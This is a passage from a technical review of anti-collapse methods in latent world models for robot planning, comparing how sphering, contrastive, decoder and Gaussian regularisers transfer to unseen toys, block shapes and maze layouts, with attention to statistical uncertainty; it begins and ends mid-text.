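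Comparing views nine actions apart would reveal the error, because nine turns in the same direction would seem to change nothing. *Sensorimotor World Models* acknowledges that earlier theoretical work contains counterexamples to single-step inverse models and leaves multi-step versions for future work.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove what several steps can guarantee in linear systems. Their concern is instability, as in a pole that falls over unless the agent keeps correcting it. Suppose the state has two numbers that change as follows:

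x′ = 1.2x + a

y′ = 0.5y + a

Without any action, x grows and y decays. An encoder that keeps only y can predict it exactly, and if y is Gaussian, rescaling it also satisfies SIGReg. Consecutive values of y also identify the action, since a = y′ − 0.5y. But an agent that sees only y can't stop x from growing.

Over two steps, y becomes 0.25y + 0.5a₁ + a₂. This one number can't determine both actions, so the encoder also needs x, which becomes 1.44x + 1.2a₁ + a₂. Toso and colleagues prove that, in general, if the first and last embeddings determine all the actions in between, the encoder has kept every direction that those actions can reach. In their linear simulations, including one of a pole balanced on a cart, a controller stabilised the system when it used embeddings trained this way, but not when it used embeddings trained with SIGReg.

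The guarantee requires recovering the actions exactly, which soon becomes impossible as the sequence gets longer. With three actions, the example has three unknowns and two equations, so different sequences lead to the same state. On the turntable, this happens after only two actions, because raising the camera and then turning the car gives the same view as turning the car and then raising the camera.

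### Predicting the change in joint angles

*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity in its model, PSG-JEPA, by having the extra network predict instead how much the robot's joint angles changed between two pictures one, two or three steps apart. The two states completely determine this change, whatever actions the robot took, and the number of values to predict doesn't grow with the number of steps. A second network recovers the robot's current state, including its joint angles and gripper, from each embedding alone.

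PSG-JEPA keeps SIGReg, so its results don't show that joint angles alone can prevent collapse. Yan and colleagues tested the frozen embeddings with a planner, a trained network that outputs actions directly from the current and goal embeddings. After five rounds of training this planner on Cube, success was 95.0% with PSG-JEPA and 80.7% with LeWorldModel. Removing the joint-change term from PSG-JEPA lowered success to 81.3%, while removing the single-embedding term lowered it only to 93.3%, so predicting the change accounts for most of the gain.

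PSG-JEPA also outperformed a LeWorldModel that predicts the action. With a quarter of the data and ten rounds of planner training on Cube, PSG-JEPA reached 88.2% and the action-predicting model reached 77.5%. On Scene, with all the data, the gap was smaller, 88.2% against 85.8%. This planner doesn't measure distances or use the predictor, so these results are weak evidence about planning by search.

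A test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to that case. On Reacher, without SIGReg, they replaced the action with the change in joint angles as the prediction target and got 80.5% success, compared with 81.3% for the action itself. Predicting the change in joint angles prevented collapse but gave no advantage over predicting the action. The choice of target still matters, because predicting the change in the fingertip's position gave only 64.9%.

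Joint angles describe the robot, so predicting them doesn't directly train the encoder to represent objects such as a cube or a drawer. It also requires sensor readings, on top of the recorded actions that the forward predictor already needs, and most video has neither. V-JEPA 2 could train its encoder on internet video only because that stage needed no actions.

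## Which remedy fits training objects and which transfers: the toy-viewpoint experiment

Hlynsson and colleagues tested sphering, a contrastive loss and a decoder in the same system, LARP, on the same toys. They kept the encoder's architecture, the predictor and the planner the same, so the three remedies can be compared more directly than if the results came from separate papers.

### The toys, the data and the trials

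NORB contains 50 toys in five categories, including ten cars. *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (Huang and LeCun, 2005) lists camera heights from 30 to 70 degrees above the horizontal and six lighting conditions. Each toy has 972 pictures from one camera. Hlynsson and colleagues trained on nine randomly chosen cars and held out the tenth. The encoder and predictor learned from 25,600 transitions.

The nine cars have only 8,748 pictures and 33,048 possible transitions. If the 25,600 samples are random, a given picture has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in none of them. Success on a training car therefore measures planning among familiar pictures, and an encoder that memorised them could do well.

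In each trial, the start and goal show the same toy under the same lighting. Hlynsson and colleagues drew the distance along the turntable and the distance in camera height uniformly, so trials need about 8.5 actions on average and 17 at most. The limit is fewer than twice the minimum number of actions, so a trial that needs nine actions allows 17, enough for four wrong moves and four corrections, but a trial that needs only one allows no mistakes.

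The planner's best-first search skips any path that reorders the actions of a path it has already evaluated, because the order doesn't change the final view here. There are 65,536 sequences of eight actions, but only 165 if order doesn't matter. The agent also never tries the same action twice from the same view, which keeps it from getting stuck in a loop.

Hlynsson and colleagues used Laplacian Eigenmaps, which computes an embedding from a graph of neighbouring pictures, to see how the search behaves with a good embedding. The views of one toy car formed a tube in the three-dimensional embedding, and the predicted distance to the goal fell almost steadily as the agent approached it. The method can't easily embed new pictures, so it served only as a best case.

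### Results on the training car and the held-out car

Each cell in the table gives the success rate on a training car, then on the held-out car, with the difference in brackets. The rates are averages over ten separately trained systems with 100 trials each.

| Dimensions | Sphering | Decoder | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% / 40.1% (45.0) | 51.1% / 42.4% (8.7) | 82.7% / 58.0% (24.7) |
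| 16 | 85.2% / 42.6% (42.6) | 51.9% / 45.2% (6.7) | 74.1% / 59.3% (14.8) |
| 32 | 89.8% / 51.9% (37.9) | 77.8% / 61.7% (16.1) | 72.3% / 59.4% (12.9) |
| 64 | 93.9% / 53.7% (40.2) | 79.5% / 63.0% (16.5) | 64.1% / 60.5% (3.6) |
| 96 | 41.1% / 37.8% (3.3) | 58.0% / 51.9% (6.1) | 59.3% / 56.8% (2.5) |

Random actions succeeded in 3.5% of trials on either car. The frozen VGG16 encoder, with 902 dimensions, reached 62.4% on the training car and 55.1% on the held-out car.

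With 64 dimensions, sphering is the best remedy on the training car and the worst on the held-out car, where the decoder is best. The contrastive encoder does almost as well on the held-out car as on the training car at this size. But as the embedding gets smaller, its success rate rises steadily from 59.3% to 82.7% on the training car, while staying between 56.8% and 60.5% on the held-out car.

With each remedy at the size that works best on the training car (64 dimensions for sphering and the decoder, 8 for the contrastive loss), the training-car rates are 93.9% for sphering, 82.7% for the contrastive loss and 79.5% for the decoder. The order reverses on the held-out car, where the decoder reaches 63.0%, the contrastive loss 58.0% and sphering 53.7%. Better fit doesn't always mean worse transfer, though, since the sphered encoder improved on both cars as it grew from 8 to 64 dimensions.

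The decoder needs more dimensions than the other two. Its success on the training car rises from 51.9% to 77.8% between 16 and 32 dimensions, probably because a smaller embedding has to use most of its capacity for whatever changes the most pixels, such as lighting and the car's shape.

At 96 dimensions, sphering's success on the training car falls by more than half. The gap of 3.3 points between the two cars doesn't show good transfer, because the encoder no longer works well on either. Hlynsson and colleagues suspect numerical instability. A small batch could also cause such a sudden drop, because sphering needs more pictures in a batch than dimensions. A batch of 65 to 96 pictures would be large enough for 64 dimensions but not for 96.

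VGG16 is a useful baseline for the gaps because its encoder never trained on any of these cars. Its 7.3-point drop must come from the predictor, which did train on the nine cars, from a difference in difficulty between the two test cars, or from chance. The contrastive encoder beat VGG16 on the held-out car at every size, while the sphered encoder never did.

### How far the differences can be trusted

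Hlynsson and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.3 over the ten systems. These must be fractions of 1, meaning 10 to 30 percentage points, because chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points over 100 trials at a success rate near 50%. Systems trained in the same way therefore differed a lot.

An average over ten such systems has a standard error of 3 to 9 points, and a difference between two averages has one of 4 to 13. By this measure:

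- The 40-point drop of the sphered encoder is at least three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be noise.
- Sphering's 30-point lead over the contrastive loss on the training car, with 64 dimensions, is at least two.
- The decoder's 9-point lead over sphering on the held-out car is between 0.7 and 2.1, which is weak evidence.
- The decoder's lead of 2.5 points over the contrastive loss on that car means nothing.

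These errors cover only the variation between training runs. With only one held-out car, we can't estimate how much the results would vary from car to car. If this car resembles one of the nine in a way that suits the decoder, a different split could reverse the order. The training-car results also come from a single car.

Hlynsson and colleagues chose 64 dimensions for their later experiments because that size had the highest success rate averaged over both cars and all three remedies, 69.1% against 68.8% with 32 dimensions. Because they used the held-out car in this choice, it was no longer a completely fresh test. This did little harm to the comparison, since the remedies rank in the same order on the held-out car when each one's size is chosen on the training car alone.

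They conclude that none of the three remedies is clearly superior, as does Hlynsson (2021) in *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment.

### Toy soldiers and other figures

A harder test used four of NORB's human figures, with encoders and predictors trained only on the cars. The comparison added three encoders trained on single pictures, without actions. The variational autoencoder (VAE) and the convolutional autoencoder are trained to reconstruct the picture, while UMAP is designed to keep similar pictures close together. Every encoder in the comparison except VGG16 had 64 dimensions, and each success rate comes from 1,000 trials.

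| Figure | LARP, contrastive | LARP, sphering | LARP, decoder | VAE | VGG16 | UMAP | Convolutional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling soldier | 22.7% | 18.4% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| Standing soldier | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.6% | 13.1% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Native American with bow | 12.1% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 13.6% | 11.8% | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| Cowboy with rifle | 20.7% | 15.8% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
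| Mean of the four | 16.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 13.7% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |

The success rates of all three LARP encoders fell by more than two thirds on the held-out car. The encoders still did much better than a random agent, which ignores the pictures and so would again succeed in about 3.5% of trials.

The order changed again, so that at 64 dimensions each remedy came first once, second once and last once across the training car, the held-out car and the figures. One would expect this if the differences on new objects are small and mostly noise, but it would be hard to explain if one remedy simply transferred better.

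The sampling error of the means supports this. A success rate of 16% over 1,000 trials has a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points. The standard error is about 0.6 points for a mean of four such rates, and about 0.8 for the difference between two such means. The contrastive loss leads sphering by 0.5 points and the decoder by 1.4, so neither lead reaches two standard errors.

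The true uncertainty is larger because this calculation treats the choice of trials as the only source of chance. If the results came from ten trained systems whose success rates had a standard deviation of only 5 points, each mean would have a standard error of at least 1.6 points. The choice of human figures adds more uncertainty, since the contrastive encoder beat the sphered one by 4.3 and 4.9 points on two figures and lost by 4.2 and 3.1 on the other two. Its estimated lead for human figures in general is therefore 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.4.

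The evidence that training for prediction helps at all is slightly better. The LARP encoders averaged 1.6 to 3.0 points more than the VAE and 2.6 to 4.0 more than VGG16. Hlynsson and colleagues write that their approach beat VGG16 on every toy figure. This is true of the encoders trained with sphering and with the decoder, but the contrastive encoder did worse than VGG16 on the standing soldier.

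In two-dimensional plots of the kneeling soldier's embeddings, the pictures grouped mainly by lighting, then by turntable angle within each group, and finally by camera height. The groups were clearer for VGG16 and the convolutional autoencoder than for LARP, yet planning worked less well with those two, so clear groups in such a plot are poor evidence that an embedding suits a planner.

### Obstacles and reinforcement learning

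Another test used the same images but changed which moves were allowed. Hlynsson and colleagues trained the contrastive version of LARP and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DQN (Deep Q-Networks), until each succeeded in 80% of trials on a car. They then blocked 45 of the 162 views, those whose camera height was a multiple of 10 degrees and whose angle was a multiple of 40. An agent that tried to enter a blocked view stayed where it was.

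LARP lost about 10% of its performance and PPO lost about 50%. PPO soon recovered with further training, but DQN did not recover in the time available. LARP received no further training.

Much of LARP's robustness may come from its planner. No two blocked views are neighbours, so there is always a way round, and the rule against repeating an action makes the agent try something else after one failed move. A policy that always takes its top-ranked action can push against the same obstacle until it reaches its action limit. The encoder sees the same pictures as before, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to new objects. It also can't be used to compare remedies, because only one was tested.

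Learning speed was compared on a car seen in training. LARP reached 93.9% after 25,600 transitions, when the best PPO run had reached 70.5%. That PPO run needed 41,300 transitions to pass 93.9%, and the average over PPO runs needed about 55,000. DQN learned much more slowly. World Models, a system by Ha and Schmidhuber that compresses images with a VAE and then trains a small controller, levelled off at the performance PPO had reached after about 8,000 steps.

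LARP's advantage here depends on the remedy. Its 93.9% comes from sphering with 64 dimensions, the best of the 15 combinations in the table. The decoder's 79.5% would still have beaten the best PPO run at 25,600 transitions, but the contrastive version's 64.1% would not. PPO and DQN used default settings, and none of these methods was tested on the held-out car. LARP also takes longer to act because it runs the predictor for every option, while PPO needs one pass through its network.

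In later tests, Hlynsson gave LARP's encoder to reinforcement learning agents without the predictor or the search. When balancing a pole on a cart, agents learned worse with it than with the alternatives, and in a maze of four rooms they made no progress. These tasks reward quick reactions or exploration, so they don't measure how well the embedding supports planning. But the results suggest that LARP's good results come from the encoder, predictor and search together.

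### Why the sphered encoder might lose so much

With 64 dimensions, sphering's gap between success on the training car and on the held-out one is 23.7 points larger than the decoder's. Sphering's higher success on the training car accounts for 14.4 of those points, and its lower success on the held-out car accounts for the other 9.3. An explanation therefore has to cover both its unusually good fit and its somewhat worse transfer. None of the following hypotheses has been tested directly on these toys.

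**Amplified weak directions.** Sphering magnifies directions in which the training pictures hardly differ, including any that contain mostly noise. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, show how this can harm a model that learns from whitened inputs. In a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero, the share of a direction's final weight that the model has learned by time t is

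1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. With variances of 1 and 0.01, the model has learned 95% of the first weight and 3% of the second at t = 3. If the strong direction is signal and the weak one is noise, stopping there filters out the noise. After whitening, the model has learned 95% of both.

LARP's predictor receives whitened embeddings, so this could happen there. However, Wadia and colleagues expect little harm when there are far more examples than dimensions, and LARP has 25,600 transitions for at most 96 dimensions. But for differences between cars, the sample is only nine cars.

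Whitening can also improve transfer. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study linear classifiers biased towards small weights. To affect the output equally, a feature with a variance of 25 needs only a fifth of the weight that a feature with a variance of 1 needs, so the classifier tends to rely on the high-variance feature even if it is misleading. In one simulation, a high-variance feature matched the correct label 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing. Whitening made the classifier almost perfect on the test data, provided there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. They warn that whitening greatly inflates uninformative coordinates when the covariance matrix is nearly singular, and they adjust the estimated variances to limit this.

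So whether amplification helps depends on what the weak directions contain. LARP's results give this hypothesis little support. A larger embedding should have more weak directions to magnify, but the gap fell from 45.0 points with 8 dimensions to 40.2 with 64, and success on the held-out car rose. Imprecise power iteration is also an unlikely cause, because it has the least to compute with 8 dimensions, where the gap was larger.

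An agent encodes one picture at a time, so the sphering layer has to use stored statistics, which describe the nine training cars. If these statistics don't fit a new car, the layer distorts the distances between that car's embeddings and gives the predictor inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024) provide indirect support in *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*. They added a whitening layer to the end of image encoders trained with six methods, and accuracy on test photographs generally improved, by 1 to 5%. Unlike a frozen layer, theirs computed new statistics for every test batch. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so frozen statistics might have worked just as well.

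**Each car can have its own code.** The prediction loss allows the same view of two cars to have different embeddings. Suppose the encoder represents the turntable angle θ as a point on a circle, at θ for one car and at θ + 90 degrees for another. A turn of 20 degrees moves both points by 20 degrees, so the predictor can be exact. The coordinates can also satisfy the sphering constraint, and distances between views of the same car are correct. But if a new car looks like the first from the front and like the second from the side, its embedding could jump an extra 90 degrees around the circle as the car turns.

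This would explain why sphering can fit the training cars so well and still transfer badly. It would also be consistent with the decoder's smaller gap, since a decoder has less to learn if all front views share a code. The contrastive loss leaves the encoder the same freedom as sphering does, and its gap reaches 24.7 points at 8 dimensions.

The encoder may also use some coordinates only to identify the car. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in LeWorldModel, called static collapse. The model can satisfy SIGReg while relying on the unchanging background, and planning suffers. But identifying the car can't fully explain LARP's results. With nine cars, at most eight uncorrelated coordinates can depend only on the car. The 8-dimensional encoder can't have used all eight of its coordinates this way, because it still reached 85.1%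 on the training car.

The encoder may place the new car's views sensibly while the predictor, trained on nine cars, misjudges how actions move them. Small errors would then grow along a path. VGG16's gap of 7.3 points roughly indicates the size of this effect with an encoder that was not fitted to the training cars, but a predictor working with sphered embeddings might do worse.

### An experiment that could separate them

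NORB contains every view of every toy, so an experiment can test each explanation by changing one part of the system.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the sphering statistics with the held-out car included | frozen statistics | success on the held-out car rises without retraining |
| Add a small constant to every variance before sphering, and retrain | amplified weak directions | the gap shrinks while success on training cars stays high |
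| Train on 3, 9 and 49 toys with the same number of transitions | a separate code for each car | the gap shrinks as the number of toys grows |
| Let the agent compare the true embeddings of neighbouring views instead of predicted ones | a predictor that doesn't transfer | most of the gap disappears |

The new statistics should come from a mixture of the held-out car and the training cars. Embeddings of a single car hardly vary along the directions that identify it, so sphering with statistics from that car alone would magnify those directions and could create the problem the test is meant to detect.

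In the last test, the agent should move one step at a time to the neighbouring view whose embedding is nearest to the goal's. A full search would not test the embeddings, because the goal's own picture is always at distance zero and a long enough search would find it.

One can also check directly for separate codes by fitting a simple model that predicts the turntable angle from the embeddings of eight training cars, then applying it to the ninth. If it fails on the ninth car, the cars don't share a code. If it works there but fails on the held-out car, the encoder has learned a common code that doesn't extend to new cars.

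Each of the ten cars should be held out in turn, and the embedding size should be chosen using only the training cars. Batch size should be chosen with the same care, because in *VIScore* (2026) the ranking of two regularisers on unseen shapes reversed when one used larger batches.

If systems differ by 20 points, as the middle of the reported range suggests, a 9-point difference between remedies would reach three standard errors with about 80 systems per remedy. Ten held-out cars with eight training runs each would provide that many, though differences between cars could raise the number needed.

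## Later tests on unseen shapes and layouts

On LARP's one held-out car, the decoder did best and sphering did worst, but the margins were too small to trust. Several groups have since tested latent world models on blocks, walls and mazes absent from training. Most of these tests modify PushT, where the agent must move a small round pusher and a T-shaped block to their positions in a goal image.

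### Six shapes in place of the T

In *VIScore*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine trained LeWorldModel on recordings of an expert pushing a T-shaped block. They tested it on an L, a Z, a plus sign, an I, a small T and a square. To make the test recordings, they replayed the expert's actions from the same starting positions, with the new block in place of the T. The goal was the picture 25, 50 or 75 steps later in the recording, and the agent had twice that many steps to reach it.

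They also trained a version with VISReg, a regulariser that has the same Gaussian target as SIGReg, and kept the architecture, data and planner the same.

| Regulariser and batch size | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, 128 | 79.1% | 61.8% | 44.3% |
| VISReg, 128 | 77.4% | 59.7% | 41.8% |
| VISReg, 256 | 82.0% | 62.2% | 44.3% |
| VISReg, 512 | 82.0% | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| Random actions | 10.1% | 7.3% | 3.0% |

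The reported margins for the trained models are 0.7 to 1.3 points. These are probably standard errors over many trials, since 50 trials would give a standard error of nearly 6 points. If so, SIGReg leads by 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors at each distance when the batch size is the same, which is weak evidence. With a batch of 512, VISReg leads by 2.5 standard errors at 25 steps and by less than one at the longer distances.

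On the T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 91% of trials at 25 steps, about 12 points more than on the new shapes. At longer distances, however, it did better on the new shapes than on the T, with 61.8% against 44% at 50 steps and 44.3% against 21% at 75. The trials with new shapes are probably easier, since the model is unlikely to handle unfamiliar blocks better than the one it trained on.

Replaying the actions could explain this. The expert chose them for a T, so they may miss a block of another shape or push it only briefly. Wu and colleagues note that some blocks, such as the Z and the plus sign, can stop moving early in a recording. The agent then has little to do except move the pusher to its target. Random actions rarely do that, so their 10.1% doesn't measure how many trials require pushing. A better baseline would be a controller that ignores the block and drives the pusher straight to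 its target.

### Centre, scale and shape

*VISReg* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives two reasons for replacing SIGReg: its weak gradient near collapse, and its use of a single statistic for both the spread of the embeddings and the shape of their distribution. VISReg has a separate term for each. For a batch of B embeddings with D coordinates, mean μ and standard deviations σⱼ, its terms are

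centre = (1/D) ‖μ‖²

scale = (1/D) Σⱼ (1 − σⱼ)²

shape = (1/(KB)) Σₖ ‖sort(Z̃wₖ) − q‖²

Z̃ contains the embeddings, centred and divided by their standard deviations. The vectors wₖ are K random directions, and q lists B evenly spaced quantiles of a standard Gaussian. The shape term projects the batch onto each direction, sorts the projected values and compares each one with the quantile of the same rank.

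With a batch of four, for example, q could be −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. If two projections are at −1 and two at 1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the centre and scale losses are both zero, but the shape loss is 0.24.

The scale term has a slope of −2(1 − σ) when all the standard deviations shrink together. At σ = 0.01 the slope is −1.98, so the term still pushes strongly away from collapse.

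Separate terms can also be weighted separately. Wu and colleagues had found that doubling the shape weight and halving the other two raised accuracy from 32.1% to 35.1% on a set of photographs with many rare classes. On Reacher, the same change cut planning success from 78% to 12%. Removing the shape term, which also keeps coordinates from duplicating one another, left success at 24%. These are single figures without error margins, but they are a clear reason not to choose a world model's regulariser by its results in image recognition.

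### Why batch size matters

Even a batch drawn from a Gaussian doesn't match the quantiles exactly, because it is a finite sample. Wu and colleagues give the lowest expected shape loss for a batch of size B as about ln(ln B)/B, which is 0.012 for a batch of 128 and 0.0036 for 512. The gradient of this remaining loss keeps moving embeddings that already have the right distribution. For Gaussian embeddings, SIGReg's statistic has the same average at any batch size, and only its sampling noise shrinks as the batch grows.

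They conclude that larger batches helped VISReg on new shapes by bringing its embeddings closer to a Gaussian. This may be right, but batch size also affects the rest of training. With the same number of epochs, a batch of 512 gives a quarter as many weight updates as a batch of 128, and each update has a less noisy prediction gradient. Their table lists 128 as SIGReg's best batch size but has no SIGReg results at 256 or 512. Going from 256 to 512 also nearly halves VISReg's residual loss without changing its success at 25 steps. Computing only the regulariser on a larger batch, with the rest of training unchanged, could separate the two explanations.

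### One set of trials can mislead

An evaluation's random seed determines which 50 starts and goals the agent faces. Wu and colleagues tested models on the ordinary tasks, without new shapes, and compared results on the seed from the LeWorldModel paper with averages over three new seeds.

| Task | SIGReg, usual seed | VISReg, usual seed | SIGReg, new seeds | VISReg, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
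| PushT | 96% | 98% | 91% | 92% |
| Reacher | 86% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| TwoRoom | 87% | 97% | 90% | 92% |

VISReg's lead on TwoRoom shrank from 10 points with the usual seed to 2 points with the new seeds, and its 7-point deficit on Reacher disappeared. Both models did worse on PushT with the new seeds, so the usual seed probably draws easier trials.

### VIScore

Planning trials are slow as well as noisy. Wu and colleagues therefore propose VIScore, which takes about seven seconds per model. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

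- Veracity is erf(d / (2√2 σ)). Here d is the distance between embeddings that corresponds to the task's tolerance for success, and σ is the typical error after five predicted steps. If σ is half of d, veracity is 0.68. If they are equal, it is 0.38.
- Influence is min(m/82, 1), where m measures, in nats, how many outcomes the agent's actions can produce that are distinguishable despite the predictor's errors.
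- Sobriety is 1 − p. For 64 recorded action sequences, a small search looks for another sequence that the model predicts will end closer to the recorded outcome. The fraction of searches that succeed is p. A high p means that a planner can easily exploit the predictor's mistakes.

On 103 saved models from training runs not used to choose its constants, the score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with planning success. The correlation was 0.61 for how well a simple readout recovers the physical state from the embedding. On 23 models from four other training methods, the score's correlation was 0.75. The score did not work on Cube, where success depends on whether the gripper closes on the block, because none of the three numbers measures that.

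VIScore could help compare remedies with little compute, but the evidence for it doesn't cover unseen objects. The maze task that Wu and colleagues held out was new to the score, but the models they scored on it had already trained in that maze.

### Thirteen changes to PushT

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *stable-worldmodel*, a paper on a software platform for changing one property of a simulated scene at a time. They trained LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM on expert recordings of the T. The models succeeded in 94%, 78% and 92% of trials when the goals came from expert recordings. The team then took the starts and goals from recordings of a random policy and changed 13 properties in turn. The table shows the results for seven of the changes and the average over all 13.

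| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Block's shape | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Block's size | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Block's colour | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Pusher's shape | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Pusher's colour | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the T-shaped marking | 14.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Background colour | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
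| Average of all 13 changes | 18.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

Changing the block's shape hurts LeWorldModel's performance no more than changing the pusher's colour. Recolouring the green T-shaped marking hurts it almost as much, although the marking is only a visual reference and doesn't show where the block should go. The encoder seems to handle any unfamiliar image badly, so the fall from 50.8% to 12.0% is probably weak evidence of how the model copes with the physics of unfamiliar blocks.

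PLDM and LeWorldModel have the same architecture on this platform and differ mainly in their anti-collapse terms, so comparing them is mainly a test of those terms. Their averages are equal, and the only large gap is PLDM's 26-point lead with a new pusher shape. If each figure comes from 50 trials, as the multiples of 2% suggest, this gap is 2.8 standard errors. That would be convincing for a single planned comparison, but it is less convincing here because this gap is the largest of 13 comparisons.

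### Why one test gives 79% and the other 12%

The tests agree on more than their results suggest.

| | Wu and colleagues | Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | expert pushing the T | expert pushing the T |
| Test starts and goals | expert's actions for the T, replayed with a new block | recordings of a random policy |
| Steps to the goal | 25 (also 50 and 75) | 25 |
| Steps allowed | 50 (also 100 and 150) | 50 |
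| Planner | cross-entropy method, 300 sequences, 30 rounds | cross-entropy method, 300 sequences, 30 rounds |
| LeWorldModel on the T | 91%, with goals from expert recordings | 50.8%, with goals from random recordings |
| LeWorldModel on new blocks | 79.1% | 12.0% |

The source of the goals probably accounts for much of the 67-point gap, which is too large for the planner to explain. LeWorldModel's score fell 43 points when the goals came from random instead of expert recordings, with the scene unchanged. DINO-WM's score fell 72 points from the same switch and only 12 more with the new block shape.

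In the replayed recordings, the pusher still follows paths like those in the training data, and only the block is unfamiliar. A random policy also puts the pusher and block in arrangements that an expert rarely produces, and the effects of the unfamiliar block and unfamiliar arrangements may compound. The easy trials in the replay test widen the gap further.

Neither figure is therefore a good estimate of how well LeWorldModel pushes unfamiliar blocks in general. A good estimate would need an expert to push each new block to its own goal, and every trial would have to require moving the block at least a minimum distance.

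### Training on several shapes

Other groups train on several block shapes, which gives the model a chance to learn that shapes vary. In PushObj, a test that Zhou and colleagues introduced with DINO-WM, models train on four shapes and are tested on two new ones. DINO-WM succeeded in 34% of trials. DINOv2 with one vector per image and DreamerV3 each reached 18%, R3M 16%, and ResNet and IRIS 14% each.

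This 34% is not directly comparable with DINO-WM's 90% on the ordinary T, because the training data also differ. Zhou and colleagues replayed expert recordings with added noise for the T, but sampled 20,000 trajectories at random for PushObj.

Yin, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes*, used the same kind of trial to measure success on training shapes and new ones. They trained three world models on an I, a square, a Z and a small T, and tested them on these and on an L, a larger T and a plus sign. They discarded trials in which the pusher first had to move around the block. In the remaining trials, the block had to move 45 pixels and turn 37 degrees on average, so moving the pusher alone was not enough to succeed.

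| Model | Training shapes (200 trials) | New shapes (150 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| DINO-WM | 31.0% | 18.7% |
| JEPA-WM | 63.0% | 28.7% |

JEPA-WM, like DINO-WM, trains a predictor on top of frozen DINOv2 features. Its performance dropped more than any other model's on new shapes, but it was still the best model there. It did as poorly on the larger T as on the other new shapes, succeeding in 14 of 50 trials, compared with 34 for the small T.

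The new shapes don't seem to be inherently much harder. Yin and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5, a general vision-language model, choose the actions after studying four recorded interactions with the training shapes. It succeeded in 67.5% of trials on those shapes and 62.7% on the new ones. The world models' larger drops in success therefore come mostly from what they learned, or failed to learn, about shape.

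Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaJEPA* that a model that uses a stop-gradient did substantially worse on new shapes. They trained it on blocks shaped like a T, an L, a Z and a plus sign, and kept the colours the same for the new blocks. They also required the pusher to touch the block at least once in every test recording. The model's success on the new shapes nearly doubled when it took one training step after each executed chunk of actions.

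In pictures decoded from the model's predictions, an unseen block sometimes looked like the most similar training shape. The encoder may be treating new blocks as familiar ones, but the decoder was also trained only on familiar blocks, so it might draw them whatever the embedding contained.

*AdaJEPA* lets its model learn from the new object, so it measures how quickly the model adapts as well as how well it transfers. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also lets its model learn from the new object. Before planning, the agent makes random moves with the unseen block and stores the results in a memory that the predictor can use. Success rates from such tests aren't comparable with those of a model that is first shown the block during the trial.

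### Unseen walls and mazes

New layouts have been easier for world models than new blocks. Zhou and colleagues trained models on rooms with varying wall and door positions, then tested them on unseen positions. DINO-WM succeeded in 82% of trials, DreamerV3 in 76%, DINOv2 with one vector in 64%, R3M and ResNet in 40% each, and IRIS in 6%. If each figure comes from 50 trials, as in their main tests, DINO-WM's lead over DreamerV3 is less than one standard error. DreamerV3's encoder, which was trained by reconstruction, may therefore transfer to new layouts about as well as DINOv2's frozen features.

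ResNet did better with unseen walls than in the experiment with one fixed wall, where it scored 12%. The varied rooms came with 10,240 training trajectories instead of 1,920, and the predictor may have learned more about walls from their variety, so the higher score doesn't show that novelty helps.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models on gathering loose particles into a square, with fewer than half as many particles as in training. The average distance from the target shape was 0.63 for DINO-WM, 0.86 for IRIS, 0.98 for ResNet and between 1.12 and 1.53 for the others. They suggest that separate patch embeddings help because each patch still resembles those seen in training, even when the whole picture has fewer particles.

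Sobal and colleagues tested PLDM in small mazes. Each maze is a four-by-four grid in which 50% to 75% of the cells are free and connected, so at most 38,506 layouts are possible. They trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, always with a million transitions of random movement, and tested on 40 others. PLDM had the highest success rate and could solve new mazes even after training on only five layouts.

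The baselines were five reinforcement learning methods that learn a policy or value function and don't plan with a predictor. The baselines scored between 97% and 100% on a single fixed maze, where PLDM scored 99%, but they mostly failed on new layouts. Sobal and colleagues also grouped test mazes by the number of cells that differed from the nearest of the five training mazes. Every method except PLDM got worse as this number grew, although each group had only 25 trials.

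This is good evidence for planning with a learned model, but not for PLDM's anti-collapse terms, because none of the baselines is a world model that prevents collapse in a different way. PLDM's architecture may also explain much of its performance. Its maze embedding keeps a spatial grid, and its predictor applies the same small filters everywhere, so what it learns about hitting one wall applies to walls elsewhere.

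### Which comparisons isolate the anti-collapse term

Only two of these comparisons come close to changing the anti-collapse term alone.

| Comparison | What differs besides protection against collapse | Result on unseen objects or scenes |
|---|---|---|
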